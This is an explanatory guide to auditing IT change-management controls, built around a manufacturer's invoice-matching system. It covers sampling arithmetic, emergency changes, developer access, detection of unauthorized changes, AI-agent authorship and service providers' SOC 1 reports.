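In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one program change from start to finish, using the same documents and systems as the company's staff, much as the PCAOB describes for a financial transaction. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing department wants the match to accept freight charges that suppliers bill on a separate line. The third edition of *IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), sets out the usual steps. Someone writes up the request, with a plan for testing the change and another for undoing it. Staff assess the costs and risks, the requester approves the proposal, and a committee called a change advisory board authorizes it. Staff then test the change in a copy of the system, approve it for release and install it. Afterwards they check that it worked and close the request.

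At each step the auditor looks at the record and asks the person responsible what they do. The PCAOB wants some of these questions to go beyond the single case. The auditor might ask who approves releases when the usual manager is away, or what happens when a test fails on the afternoon of a release. The auditor also needs to ask whether any changes take a different route, since a sample from one route is not evidence about the others. Emergency changes often take a different route, and so do the routine, low-risk changes that the IIA calls blanket changes, which may need less testing and approval each time.

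The PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough may provide enough evidence that a control operated, depending on the risk. But walking through one change doesn't show whether staff followed the procedure all year.

### Where the list of changes comes from

Suppose the manufacturer's 26 releases contained 2,000 separate changes. The easiest way to list them is to export the year's records from the ticketing tool, where staff log requests and approvals. But that list omits any change a developer put into production without a ticket, so even a very large sample from it can't include one.

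The list therefore has to come from the production system or from the tool that installs changes there. It might be a deployment log, the modification dates of programs and settings tables, or the output of software that monitors production for altered files. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns that a list from the ticketing system may not be sufficient and that many tickets never lead to a change in production. Starting from tickets can show whether the company installed the changes it approved, but the auditor has to start from production to find unapproved changes.

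A production log can also be incomplete. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a webcast for companies, describes a case from inspections of auditors' work. The auditors of a life sciences company had concluded from system logs that nobody had made unauthorized changes to the approval process for journal entries. The logs covered only IT staff, but the company's controller also had the right to change the settings. A report's filters can also leave out changes, for example if the date range ends on November 30. KPMG advises keeping evidence of where the report comes from, how it selects records and which filters the user chose.

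Some changes in production have no ticket for a harmless reason. For example, many software vendors install patches automatically, without a request from the customer. The auditor still needs an explanation for each change that has no ticket.

If both lists are electronic, the auditor can compare them in full. The IIA suggests comparing the number of changes made in production with the number authorized and investigating any difference, because a single rogue change can do serious damage. Matching individual entries is safer, since the totals would still agree if the company failed to install one approved change and someone installed an unapproved one. But matching all 2,000 entries shows only that each change has a ticket, so the auditor still has to read a sample of the tickets.

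A company with several systems may use one change procedure for all of them. Under KPMG's handbook, managers may combine the changes into one list if staff follow the same policies, use the same kind of information and are subject to the same monitoring. The list must then cover every relevant system. In another inspection case from KPMG's webcast, an industrial manufacturer's 47 subsidiaries used about 30 different IT systems. The auditors treated the subsidiaries' controls as identical and tested only 11 of the systems.

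### What a sample of 25 can show

The PCAOB's standard on ICFR audits sets no sample size. KPMG tells managers to test more instances of a control that operates more often. According to an older (2001) edition of GAO/PCIE's *Financial Audit Manual* for US federal financial audits, how much an auditor samples generally depends on how effective they first judge the controls to be and how many deviations they expect.

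Suppose the manufacturer's auditor draws 25 of the 2,000 changes at random and finds complete evidence for all of them. If a proportion *p* of all changes deviate from the procedure, the chance that 25 random draws include none of them is about (1 − *p*)²⁵. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

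If staff skipped the procedure for more than about 11 percent of changes, a sample of 25 would show no lapses less than one time in 20. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that staff don't routinely skip the procedure. But 11 percent of 2,000 changes is more than 200, and the sample can't rule out that many lapses.

| Changes sampled | Deviations found | 95% upper limit on the deviation rate |
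|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

An auditor who expects an occasional deviation should therefore start with a larger sample. Keeping the limit below 10 percent takes 29 changes if none deviates and 46 if one does. The total number of changes hardly affects the limit. If the manufacturer made 10,000 changes a year, a sample of 25 with no deviations would still give a limit of about 11 percent, or more than 1,100 changes.

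Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. Suppose that 5 of the 2,000 changes bypassed the procedure entirely. The chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1975/2000 × 1974/1999 × 1973/1998 × 1972/1997 × 1971/1996) ≈ 0.061

The auditor would miss all five about 94 percent of the time, and would need to sample about 900 changes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that the five are on the list the auditor samples from. If they have no tickets and the list comes from the ticketing tool, the auditor has no chance of finding them in the sample.

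Auditors can accept such wide limits partly because the PCAOB requires an opinion on the company's controls as a whole, not on each one. A skipped approval also doesn't make a payment wrong by itself. This argument is reasonable for careless lapses but weaker for deliberate ones, since someone who wants to tamper with the match may need only one change. Comparing the complete lists and restricting who can install changes protect better against tampering.

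### What counts as evidence for one change

Morsella, in *ER-62 Software/Infrastructure Change Ticket for a Sample of Production Changes*, tells clients of the compliance firm Thoropass what to provide for each sampled change. The ticket should show who described the change and when, who tested it, when and with what results, who reviewed and approved it and when, and the date it went into production. For the manufacturer, the auditor might apply these requirements as follows:

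| Step | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A dated description of the change and the requester's name | A title such as "fix match" |
| Authorization | Dated approval from someone with authority over the system | Approval from another developer without that authority |
| Testing | The test cases, results, tester and date, for the version that went live | A ticked box labeled "tested" |
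| Approval to release | A sign-off dated after the tests and before the release | A sign-off dated after the release |
| Separation of duties | System records of who wrote the change and who installed it | Two names typed into the ticket |

The order of the dates matters. Suppose the purchasing manager requests the freight change on April 3 and the system's owner authorizes it on April 6. A tester runs the test cases on April 14, and the release manager approves and installs the change on April 18. If the code records show that the developer edited the program again on April 16, nobody tested the version that went live, even though the ticket looks complete.

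Tickets are often less clear than this. Sathyanarayanan, who audits technology companies' controls for the accounting firm BDO, describes them as a transcript of the engineers' conversation about a change, with the approval somewhere in it. If a manager wrote "looks good," the auditor may have to ask the engineers whether the manager was approving the plan or the release. Some teams approve changes in chat messages instead, and some companies delete these after 60 to 90 days, so the approval may be gone by the time the auditor asks for it.

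The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. For the freight change, the auditor could read the test results or run the same tests on the released version. Rerunning them gives better evidence about the program but does not show that the company's tester ran them. KPMG therefore tells managers who repeat a manual control to look for evidence that the original operator also performed it.

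The IIA expects that the person who installs a change is independent of its developers and that nobody authorizes their own change. The sampled tickets can't fully establish this separation of duties, because all 25 may list a separate release manager even though several developers also have the right to install changes. The auditor therefore checks access rights as well. If a company is too small to separate these duties, the auditor looks for a later check, such as a manager's review of the production log.

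### When a sampled change has no test record

If one of the 25 changes has no record of a test, the upper limit on the deviation rate rises from 11 to about 18 percent. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider how the deviation affects the risk of relying on the control, how much more evidence is needed, and whether the control works at all. It also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

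The cause of the deviation matters more than the percentage. It may be only a missing file, but perhaps the purchasing team's tester left in May and the company didn't find a replacement until August. In that case the auditor should look at the team's changes from those months. Drawing another 25 changes from the whole year and finding no more deviations would lower the limit to about 9 percent, but could easily miss the problem.

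The auditor also needs to know what the untested change did. If the change affected the match, someone can run the missing test now. A passing result would reduce the concern about the year's payments, but the company still released the change without evidence of a test.

### From the interim test to year-end

Testing usually begins before year-end, partly to give the company time to correct any problems the auditor finds. If the manufacturer's auditor draws the sample in early October from the 1,500 changes released by the end of September, the sample provides no direct evidence about the 500 released in the rest of the year.

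To roll the result forward, the auditor might obtain the production list for October to December, ask whether the procedure or the approvers have changed, and test a few more items. Relying on questions alone would be hard to justify if the earlier sample included a deviation.

If the manufacturer replaced its ticketing tool in November, testing a few extra items might not be enough, because the new tool may route approvals differently. KPMG advises managers to consider testing the old and new versions separately when a control has changed enough to count as a different control.

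### When the release tool enforces the rules

Many companies now install changes with an automated tool instead of relying on a release manager to do it by hand. Their developers keep code in a repository, which stores every version, and prepare each change on a separate copy called a branch. The company builds the production system from the main branch, which it protects by setting the repository to accept a change only after a set number of reviewers have approved it and automated tests have passed. The installation tool then moves the change into production.

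This can greatly reduce sampling. With a manual procedure, staff could skip the review for any of the year's 2,000 changes. A repository that enforces reviews treats every change the same way, so the auditor can test it much like the match, by inspecting the settings and confirming that it blocks an unreviewed change. In its webcast, KPMG contrasts this with manual controls, each of which can require dozens of samples. It also warns that auditors can no longer look at approval tickets in isolation and need to understand the tools that build and install changes.

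The settings then need protection. Wolters Kluwer (2024), which sells audit software, writes that automated releases shift the main risk from separation of duties to access controls within the tool. Sathyanarayanan says a common flaw is letting engineers change the branch rules at will, because an engineer could set the required number of reviewers to zero and release a change alone.

Suppose that on a Friday in May, one of the manufacturer's administrators sets the number to zero for two hours, and five changes go through without review. In December the setting is back to one, so inspecting it reveals nothing. A sample of 25 changes has a 6 percent chance of including one of the five. But the repository's activity log should show both edits to the setting, and an auditor can read every such edit. The test of an automated pipeline might therefore go as follows:

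1. Inspect the review and testing rules for each relevant repository, and the release tool's rules on who can approve what.
2. Watch the tools refuse a change that lacks a review or fails a test.
3. List everyone who could edit these rules during the year, including those who had the right only briefly.
4. Read the log of edits to the rules and find out who approved each edit and why.
5. Check whether anyone can install code in production by another route.

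For the third step, a list of administrators on a single date is not enough, because it omits anyone who gained and lost access before that date. Sathyanarayanan says companies with mature controls alert all administrators when someone edits a rule, require a second administrator to approve important edits, and review the log monthly or quarterly.

Auditors sometimes test the wrong control. In a case from KPMG's webcast, an insurance company enforced separation of duties through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's software development service, but its auditors tested an older manual process. They never examined the tool's settings to see who could approve what, so their testing of access lists was incomplete.

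The repository and release tool are also software, so they need general controls of their own. KPMG's handbook tells managers to identify the risks to each automated general control and the further controls that address them. In practice this series of controls has to stop somewhere, often with a few trusted administrators and a log they can't edit. If the administrators can edit the log, the auditor has much less reason to believe that the rules stayed in force all year.

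Even a well-protected pipeline can't guarantee a careful review. The repository records that a second person approved a change, but that person may not have read it. Automated tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Many companies keep these tests in the same repository as the program, so a developer could weaken a test in the same change that the test should have blocked. The auditor may therefore want to examine a few changes to see what the reviewers checked.

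### Code written by AI agents

AI agents can now write and review program changes, which makes it less clear who the author and reviewer are. The AI chapter in KPMG's 2025 handbook covers AI that processes transactions or carries out controls, not AI that writes code. It holds managers responsible for effective controls whatever tools they use, and tells them to assign ownership of AI tools and adapt their general controls to the risks.

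Suppose a developer at the manufacturer tells an agent to make the match faster. The agent submits the change from its own account, and the developer approves it. Because the repository shows two accounts, the change may count as independently reviewed, even though only one person knows about it. Sathyanarayanan's minimum for separation of duties is that more than one person should know about each change that reaches production, and according to KPMG's webcast, people reviewing their own work can't count as a control. Applied here, both rules suggest treating the developer as the author and requiring approval from someone else.

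The developer's review still has some value, because someone who didn't write the code may notice mistakes that its author would overlook. But if the developer misunderstood how the match should work, the agent may have followed that misunderstanding, and the developer is unlikely to catch it. The review also doesn't protect against a developer who deliberately asks for a harmful change.

If ten developers use one agent account, the repository alone can't show which of them was responsible for a change, so the auditor also needs a record of who instructed the agent. KPMG already lists inappropriate access for shared accounts among the common IT risks. An agent's account also needs the same limits as a developer's, since an agent that can both write and install changes removes the separation between the two tasks.

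An AI reviewer might reject a faulty change on one occasion and accept it on another, so testing it once is not enough. The auditor could instead give it many changes with known faults and count how many it catches. By the same arithmetic as before, a reviewer that catches 25 out of 25 could still miss up to about 11 percent of such faults, and it might do worse on other kinds of faults.

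## Emergency fixes, developer access and unauthorized changes

Sometimes a company can't wait for the usual approvals and tests. Suppose release 17 contains a fault that stops the manufacturer's match from finding any delivery records, so the match holds every invoice. The weekly payment run is due the next morning. If the change procedure had no faster route, the staff would have to miss the payments or bypass the procedure, and many would bypass it.

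COBIT treats emergency changes as a separate practice, which Kempwad describes in *COBIT BAI06.02*. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Emergency Changes*, a state rule whose wording seems to follow an older edition of COBIT, requires a process for defining, testing, documenting and authorizing changes that skip the normal change process. IIA-Australia advises companies to set up this emergency process in advance, because it is hard to design a good one during an outage.

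At the manufacturer, the developer on call turns off the comparison with delivery records, so the match checks invoices only against orders. The payments go out on time, but the system could now also pay for goods that never arrived. Staff in a hurry often get a system running again by switching off the part that is blocking it, which may be the control the auditor relies on.

### How the fast route becomes a gap

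The developer intends to repair the fault on Friday and turn the comparison back on. Once the payments have gone out, however, the matter no longer seems urgent, and the change may never get the approval that was supposed to follow. A manager who does review it has little reason to refuse, since it is already live and seems to work.

The longer the review takes, the more money goes out unchecked. If the manufacturer buys $20 million of parts a year, it pays about $55,000 a day. A review within five days limits the unchecked payments to about $275,000, while a quarterly review could let through $5 million. The reviewer also has to consider the payments already made, because turning the comparison back on does not correct them.

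Emergency access can also outlast the emergency. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) notes that emergency changes often involve powerful system tools or methods that give much broader access than staff normally need. If the developer used a shared administrator password on Thursday and nobody changes it afterwards, the developer can still use it in March, when there is no emergency.

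Some changes go through the emergency process without being urgent. A developer who is late with a new report may call it an emergency because an emergency change needs one approval and an ordinary change needs three. A change can also miss testing it needs if it is classed as maintenance. Many companies let the IT department handle maintenance, such as replacing a disk or rebuilding a database index, without involving the departments that use the system. If someone classes the repair of the match as maintenance, the purchasing department never tests it. An IT tester can confirm that the program runs, but may not know how it should treat an order that arrives in two deliveries. Under the IIA's sample audit program, both IT and business staff should test changes before release.

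### Controls on emergency changes

The usual controls define what counts as an emergency, limit the access it opens and make sure that the skipped steps happen later. Most of them appear in the third edition of the IIA's guide, which *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026) superseded in March. Bank examiners cover the subject too. For example, FCA's *Essential Practices for Information Technology*, from the agency that regulates American farm lenders, has a separate section on emergency change control. The manufacturer and its auditor might apply the controls as follows:

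| Control | What the company does | How the auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Lists the events that justify an emergency change | Compares a sample of emergency changes with the list and looks for a record of each incident |
| Quick approval | Names a few people who can approve a change at any hour | Checks who approved each sampled change and whether they did so before its release |
| Time-limited access | Opens an account in one person's name for a few hours | Compares opening and closing times for the whole year and confirms that an expired account no longer works |
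| Logging | Records what the person did, in a place that person can't edit | Looks for a known emergency change in the log and checks who can edit the log |
| Later review | Completes the skipped tests and approvals by a deadline | Calculates the days from release to final approval for every emergency change, including those still open |

Criteria for emergency changes work best if they name specific events. UNT System's *IT Change Management Standard*, written for a group of Texas universities, allows an emergency change to resolve a major incident, preserve data or install a critical security patch, so a late report would not qualify. The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* describes an emergency board to approve such changes, which is usually a subset of the regular change board and is easier to assemble at short notice.

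GAO expects the later review to happen shortly after the release and to apply the same tests and approvals as a scheduled change. It also expects managers or security administrators to check the logs periodically to confirm that every emergency change was tested and approved this way. GAO does not define "shortly," so the company has to set a deadline. An auditor can then treat a late review as a deviation, which is difficult if the policy only says "promptly."

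The auditor needs a separate sample of emergency changes. If 60 of the manufacturer's 2,000 changes were emergencies, a random sample of 25 from the full list would have about a 46 percent chance of missing them all. The list of emergencies should come from the log of emergency account use, because tickets labeled "emergency" omit any use that nobody reported. The auditor can also search all 2,000 records for changes released before their approval, which took the fast route even if they weren't labeled as emergencies.

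### What a rising share of emergencies indicates

The IIA's guide suggests tracking the percentage of changes that are emergencies, and it generally favors putting most changes through the full process. KnowledgeLeader, a subscription website for auditors, lists a high number of emergency changes as a sign of poor change management. Wolters Kluwer suggests that a high number may show IT staff are busy dealing with urgent problems.

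A rise in emergency changes can have several causes, which call for different responses. Suppose they increase at the manufacturer from 60 of 2,000 changes (3 percent) in year 1 to 240 of 2,000 (12 percent) in year 2. If most of the 240 fix faults introduced by a release in the previous few days, testing before release has probably become weaker, and the auditor has more reason to doubt the ordinary changes too. If most have no matching incident, staff are probably using the emergency process because the normal one is too slow. If most are security patches, the cause may be outside the company.

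The percentage can also rise even if the number of emergencies stays the same. If the company had the same 60 emergencies in year 2 but bundled its ordinary changes into 440 tickets, the share would again be 12 percent. The auditor therefore needs the counts as well as the percentage.

The number of emergency changes may become less useful if managers use it to judge people. The security blog post *Security metric #58* (2013) warns that staff may start calling emergency changes "urgent" or "obligatory" to avoid criticism. Those changes might then escape the close review that emergencies get, which would leave the company worse off than before it started counting. The post recommends defining each class of change explicitly and tracking the rate of all changes alongside the rate of emergencies. If emergencies fall suddenly in a year with as many outages as before, the fall should be questioned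 just as a rise would be.

### Why developer access matters without misuse

GAO's manual says programmers should not be able to move code into production or have access to production software or data. Companies often respond to an audit finding about such access by saying that nobody misused it. That may well be true, but the auditor is trying to establish whether the match tested in February is still the one in use.

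The auditor's evidence about changes comes from the change procedure, but a developer who can edit production directly can bypass it. The edit might not involve a program file. KPMG notes that in some systems the code for an automated control is a stored procedure in the database, and people with access can change it there.

How much comfort the auditor can take from finding no misuse depends on how likely the search was to find it. If *p* is the chance that someone altered the match and *d* is the chance that the search would detect an alteration, the chance of an alteration after a search that finds nothing is

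*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 5 percent. If the company only asked its developers and glanced at a log they could edit, *d* might be 20 percent, and finding nothing would lower the chance of an alteration from 5 percent to about 4 percent. With a complete, protected log and a *d* of 95 percent, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 0.3 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an auditor asks how the company looked before accepting its report that it found nothing.

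Developers can also cause problems when they use this access honestly. Suppose a developer fixes a rounding error directly in production but forgets to fix it in the repository. The company builds the next release from the repository, so the error returns. An auditor who tested the match after the fix but before that release would have tested a version that no record describes and that was soon replaced.

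If the controls over access and changes are unlikely to be effective, the 2024 edition of GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* lets the auditor skip further testing of the application controls that depend on them and report the weakness instead. Repeating the February test in December would then show only that the match worked on those two days.

Not every case of developer access is serious. The Institute of Internal Auditors observed that such access often posed little risk of a material error. The risk also depends on the kind of access. A developer who can only read production data can't alter the match. A developer who could have altered it is a minor problem if a log that person can't edit shows no logins from their account all year. The auditor has the most reason for concern if the access was broad and frequently used, and left no reliable record.

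### Small teams and teams that run what they build

A company with two developers and no other IT staff can't assign writing, testing and installing changes to different people. The IIA accepts this if the company has suitable detective or monitoring controls instead. For example, each developer might review the other's changes, the release tool might notify the finance manager of every installation, and an outside IT provider might keep the logs.

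The finance manager probably can't read code, but can ask what each change was for and whether anyone requested it. The purchasing manager could run a few faulty invoices through the match after each release that affects it. This takes a few minutes and gives more direct evidence about the control than the signature many larger companies rely on.

Larger software companies may choose to have developers also run the systems they build and respond when something breaks, on the theory that people who deal with the consequences of bad releases will write better ones. These teams can separate duties by change instead of by job. Any developer may write or approve a change, but the release tool blocks a change if its author is the only approver. The tool installs approved changes, and nobody has permanent access to production. An auditor can use a computer to compare the author and approver of all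 2,000 changes. If the tool reliably enforces the rule, this is a preventive control, and the company does not need to justify it as a substitute for one.

Many companies also periodically review who has access to their systems. KPMG describes this review as a monitoring control that can compensate when the controls over granting and removing access fail, but says it is hard to do well. Common faults are incomplete user lists, late reviews, too little evidence of the review, people reviewing their own access and slow removal of access afterwards. A two-person team can easily make any of these mistakes. The review also covers only who had access, not what they did with it. If a June review finds that a developer has had production access since January, someone still has to check what changed in those months.

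### Finding changes that nobody approved

Preventive controls sometimes fail, so a company also needs to be able to detect unauthorized changes. The IIA considers any such change unacceptable. If a company reports none every year, an auditor has to find out whether it has excellent discipline or poor detection.

**Comparing files by hash.** A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, making a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The manufacturer records each program's hash when it approves a release. Monitoring software later recalculates the hashes of the programs in production and reports any that differ. GAO lists hashes among the tools for automatically monitoring systems for unauthorized changes, whether accidental or malicious.

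Developers must not be able to change the approved hashes, because anyone who can replace both the program and its recorded hash can hide the change. If the software checks once a day at a random time, it has about an 8 percent chance of catching an altered program that is in place for two hours. If it checks on a fixed schedule, a developer who knows the schedule can avoid the check. Legitimate changes, such as a vendor's patch, also trigger alerts, and staff who receive dozens of false alarms a week may stop reading them. GAO therefore directs auditors to inspect the tool's settings and a selection of cases in which managers reviewed its output.

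For benchmarking, a matching hash is unusually good evidence that a program hasn't changed. If the match program has the same hash in December as in February, it is the same program, however many people could have changed it. But the price tolerance is usually stored in a database table that the program's hash doesn't cover. Similarly, someone can change an AI system's behavior by editing its prompt while the model's weights stay the same. The company can export the relevant settings and hash those too.

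**Reconciling deployments to approvals.** Throughout the year, a company can compare production changes with tickets the same way an auditor would. The comparison also gives the percentage of changes that follow the formal process, which ISACA's *Auditing IT Risk Associated With Change Management and Application Development* includes among its measures of change control.

Matching ticket numbers alone is a weak check, because a developer could install three versions under one approved ticket and all three would match. A better check compares the exact version that the approver saw with the version that the tool installed. Most repositories make this possible by giving each version a unique identifier. Reconciliation also depends on a complete list of deployments, and a list taken from the release tool omits any program that someone copied directly onto the server.

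**Independent review of the change list.** A reviewer who had no part in the changes reads a system-generated list of them and looks for anything strange, such as an edit to the price tolerance at 3 a.m. or a change to the match in a month when nobody in purchasing asked for one. This can reveal misuse of a valid ticket, which an automatic comparison would accept. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, from the control catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, calls for logs of access used to make changes, partly so that the organization can act if it discovers an unauthorized change. According to GAO, system and database administrators should not maintain these logs or review the reports from them.

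The manufacturer's 2,000 changes come to about 167 a month. A manager who signs off the month's list in five minutes has spent less than two seconds on each change. The auditor can ask what questions the manager raised during the year and how they were answered. If the manager raised no questions, they may have signed the lists without examining the changes.

**Signed build records.** Approvers usually review source code, but production runs the program compiled from it, and someone could tamper with that program before it reaches production. To prevent this, a build server compiles the approved code and records the source version, the build steps and the hash of the resulting program. The server signs this record with a key that developers can't use. Before installing the program, the release tool checks the signature and the hash, and it rejects a program that a developer compiled on a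 laptop. GAO's manual describes a simpler, related control, in which the company blocks software that lacks a recognized digital signature. That signature identifies who issued the program but, without a build record, doesn't connect it to particular source code.

Someone who controls the build server or steals its key can produce a valid record for a bad program. The company therefore has to protect the server at least as carefully as production.

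The four methods cover different changes:

| Unauthorized change | Hash comparison | Reconciliation | Independent review | Signed build records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer copies an altered program onto the production server | Catches it at the next check | Misses it if the list comes from the release tool | Catches it only if the list includes changes to files on the server | Block it only if the server itself refuses programs without a valid record |
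| The developer restores the original two hours later | Usually misses it if checks are daily | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
| Someone raises the price tolerance in the database | Misses it unless the check covers settings | Catches it if the list includes edits to settings | May catch it if the list includes edits to settings | Miss it |
| A developer adds unrequested code to an approved change | Misses it, because the approved hash includes the code | Misses it | Usually misses it | Miss it, but identify the source code to examine |
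| Someone changes a delivered quantity from 90 to 100 | Misses it | Misses it unless the list includes edits to data | May catch it if the list includes edits to data | Miss it |

Unrequested code in an approved change usually gets past all four. To find it, someone has to read the code before approving it or test what the program does. The altered delivery record is a data access problem, and counting the valves in the warehouse may be the best way to find it.

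An auditor can test directly whether unauthorized changes are detected. With management's permission, someone places a harmless, unapproved file among the production programs or makes a small unapproved edit to a setting that no transaction uses. The auditor sees whether anyone notices and how long it takes. The auditor can learn more from one such test than from a year of reports with no findings.

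### Separation and the speed of repairs

Engineers often object that strict separation makes outages longer. The person who understands the fault may be the developer who wrote the code, and that developer has to wait for someone else to install the repair. Suppose an outage begins at 2 a.m. and the developer finds the cause at 2:40. If it takes 30 minutes to wake a release manager and get them connected, the system stays down 30 minutes longer than if the developer could install the repair.

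The usual reply is that the developer can have access quickly as long as it is temporary and logged. A tool can check that the developer is on call and that an incident is open, then grant access for two hours. If this takes two minutes, the company saves 28 of the 30 minutes that strict separation would have added. Neither GAO nor the IIA gives measurements of the delay, and a company with a release manager on duty all night will save less time. The reply is still persuasive on speed, because finding the fault usually takes longer than opening an account.

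The case for temporary access is weaker on protection. A second person who has to install the repair might stop a bad one, whereas a log only helps someone find it later. Temporary access is therefore reasonable only if someone reviews its use soon afterward. If that job falls to the same busy staff who were up at 2 a.m., the review may be late or skipped, which is a good reason to assign it to someone else.

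The right balance also differs between systems. If the manufacturer's purchasing system is down for an extra half hour at night, probably nobody outside the company will notice, so waiting for a second person does little harm. A website that takes customers' orders around the clock would lose sales during the same half hour.

Often the company can avoid the choice by going back to the previous version. After the faulty release 17, the manufacturer could have reinstalled release 16, which had already passed its tests and approvals and still compared invoices with deliveries. A company can approve such reversals in advance and let the developer on call start one through the release tool, without direct access to production. Reversal doesn't always work. For example, if release 17 had also changed how the database stores delivery records, release 16 might not have been able to read them.

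## Relying on a service provider's report about its own changes

Suppose the manufacturer stops running its own payroll and hires an online payroll provider. Every two weeks, the manufacturer sends in its employees' hours, and the provider calculates their wages, taxes and deductions. The provider keeps changing its software, but the manufacturer's auditor can't read the code or sample the changes.

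A large provider could hardly let every customer's auditor examine its controls. Paychex, an American payroll company, had more than 730,000 clients in May 2022, according to its *SOC 1 Report* (2022). Such a provider instead hires one auditor, called the service auditor, to examine the controls and write a report for all its customers and their auditors.

The customer's auditor does not always need this report. The PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the standard for audits of companies that outsource part of their record-keeping, suggests that a customer might recalculate some of the payroll itself. The auditor can then test those recalculations instead of the provider's controls. This is practical for payroll because the customer knows what hours it submitted, but it is harder when the provider also starts the transactions, as a bank does when it invests a pension plan's money.

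### From SAS 70 to SOC 1

The AICPA set the American rules for these reports in 1992, in SAS 70, and people soon called the reports "SAS 70s." In 2011 the AICPA moved the service auditor's work to a new standard, since replaced by SSAE 18, and began calling the reports SOC 1. The international equivalent, ISAE 3402, took effect the same year. Fujitsu, for example, supplied ISAE 3402 reports on the accounting system it ran for Britain's Post Office.

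One report can serve both systems, and SAP (2023) put both names on a report about its payroll service. KPMG's *SOC reporting benchmarking* (2024) covers more than 400 reports issued from 2021 to 2023, 49 percent of them under ISAE 3402. The PCAOB kept SAS 70's approach in AS 2601, so auditors of listed American companies still use some of the older standard's terms.

SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the service auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider's controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the service auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. If the payroll company requires a test before each release, a Type 1 report dated June 30 can show that the rule existed on that day but not that staff followed it in May. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors use a Type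 1 report to plan their work, but not as evidence that the controls worked.

### What one service auditor tested

ContinuumCloud sells payroll software to behavioral health and human services organizations. ContinuumCloud's *Type 2 SOC 1* (2025) covers May 2024 to April 2025. Its first control objective is reasonable assurance that changes to applications, system software and infrastructure are "authorized, tested, approved, properly implemented, and documented." The company lists 15 controls that serve this objective, and the service auditor, A-LIGN, reported no exceptions (its term for deviations) in any of them. Four of the tests show how much the evidence varies:

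| Control | What A-LIGN did | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases need quality testing and management approval | Read the documents for a sample of releases | How many releases it sampled |
| Only authorized staff can move changes into production | Asked the development director and read the list of users | Whether anyone else had access earlier in the year |
| The code repository emails IT staff when production code changes | Read the settings and one example alert | Whether staff followed up the alerts |
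| Security patches follow the standard change process | Read the patch policy | Whether staff followed the policy |

The first and last tests have the same result, "No exceptions noted," but the first is evidence that people carried out the control, while the last is evidence only of what they were supposed to do. None of the 15 controls deals specifically with emergency changes, so a customer's auditor concerned about those changes would have to ask ContinuumCloud how it handles them.

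A-LIGN did find exceptions elsewhere. Three of five new hires in its sample and nine of twelve existing employees had not completed their security training on time. The opinion was still clean, because a service auditor judges whether the provider achieved its control objectives and can conclude that it did even if some controls failed. ContinuumCloud's managers replied that employee behavior had caused no security incidents while the annual training lapsed, but A-LIGN gave no opinion on that reply.

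Late training has little bearing on the payroll figures. But if three of five releases had gone out untested, the customer's auditor would have good reason to doubt the payroll program, whatever the overall opinion was. AS 2601 includes a model paragraph for a serious weakness of this kind, in which a provider changes its programs without independent approval or any requirement to test them. The service auditor describes the problem and then gives a favorable opinion "except for" it, so a customer's auditor who skims the opinion could miss how much it excludes.

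In KPMG's review, manual controls accounted for 89 percent of the exceptions in tests of operation, and KPMG concludes that they are the most likely to fail. That may be right, but the percentage alone does not show it, because manual controls would also produce most of the exceptions if most of the controls tested were manual.

### What the customer's auditor has to check

Under the PCAOB's standard on ICFR audits, a provider's work is part of the customer's internal control if it is part of the customer's information system. The manufacturer's auditor therefore needs evidence about payroll even though the manufacturer doesn't run the software. A Type 2 report may be enough, but the auditor must evaluate it first (paragraphs B17 to B27).

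A report covering the period to April 30 omits the last eight months for a company whose year ends on December 31. ContinuumCloud sends its customers new features every month, so there could be eight sets of changes in that gap. When the gap is significant, the PCAOB requires the auditor to ask the customer's managers what has changed at the provider since that period ended. They might know of new contract terms, different data in the reports they receive, new contacts at the provider, or errors in its processing. The auditor then decides whether to seek more evidence, depending on the length of the gap, the importance of the service, and any errors or changes found. The auditor could contact the provider through the customer, visit it, or ask for a service auditor to do more tests.

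Many providers also send a "bridge letter" covering the months since the report. Schneider Downs' *AICPA SOC Evaluation Tool* (2024), a checklist for people who use these reports, mentions bridge letters alongside questions about changes in programs. Readers can learn of a major change from a bridge letter, but it is the provider's own statement, and no service auditor has tested it.

Providers can reduce the problem by choosing a reporting period that better matches their customers' financial years. Emply, a Danish software company, says in its *Trust Center* that it moved its ISAE 3402 reports from a year ending in March to the calendar year to suit its customers. By contrast, SAP (2025) issued a payroll report covering only April to September, so an auditor who wants to rely on SAP's controls for all of 2025 also needs evidence about January to March and October to December.

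The auditor checks whether the report covers the application the customer uses, whether the tested controls matter to the customer's accounts, and what the tests found. For example, a payroll company may have several products, and a report on one may provide no evidence about another.

The customer's auditor must ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Professional organizations are one source of this information. If the customer's auditor still has doubts after reading the report, they can discuss the tests with the service auditor or review the working papers. The service auditor has to be independent of the provider, which pays for the report, but not of each customer.

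**The customer's own controls.** Providers design their controls assuming that customers will do certain things themselves. If the provider can achieve an objective only with the customer's help, the auditor has to find out whether the customer is doing those things. ContinuumCloud, for example, makes customers responsible for "validating changes that affect payroll calculations." A manufacturer that never checks a pay slip after an update is not doing this, and the provider's clean report does not make up for it.

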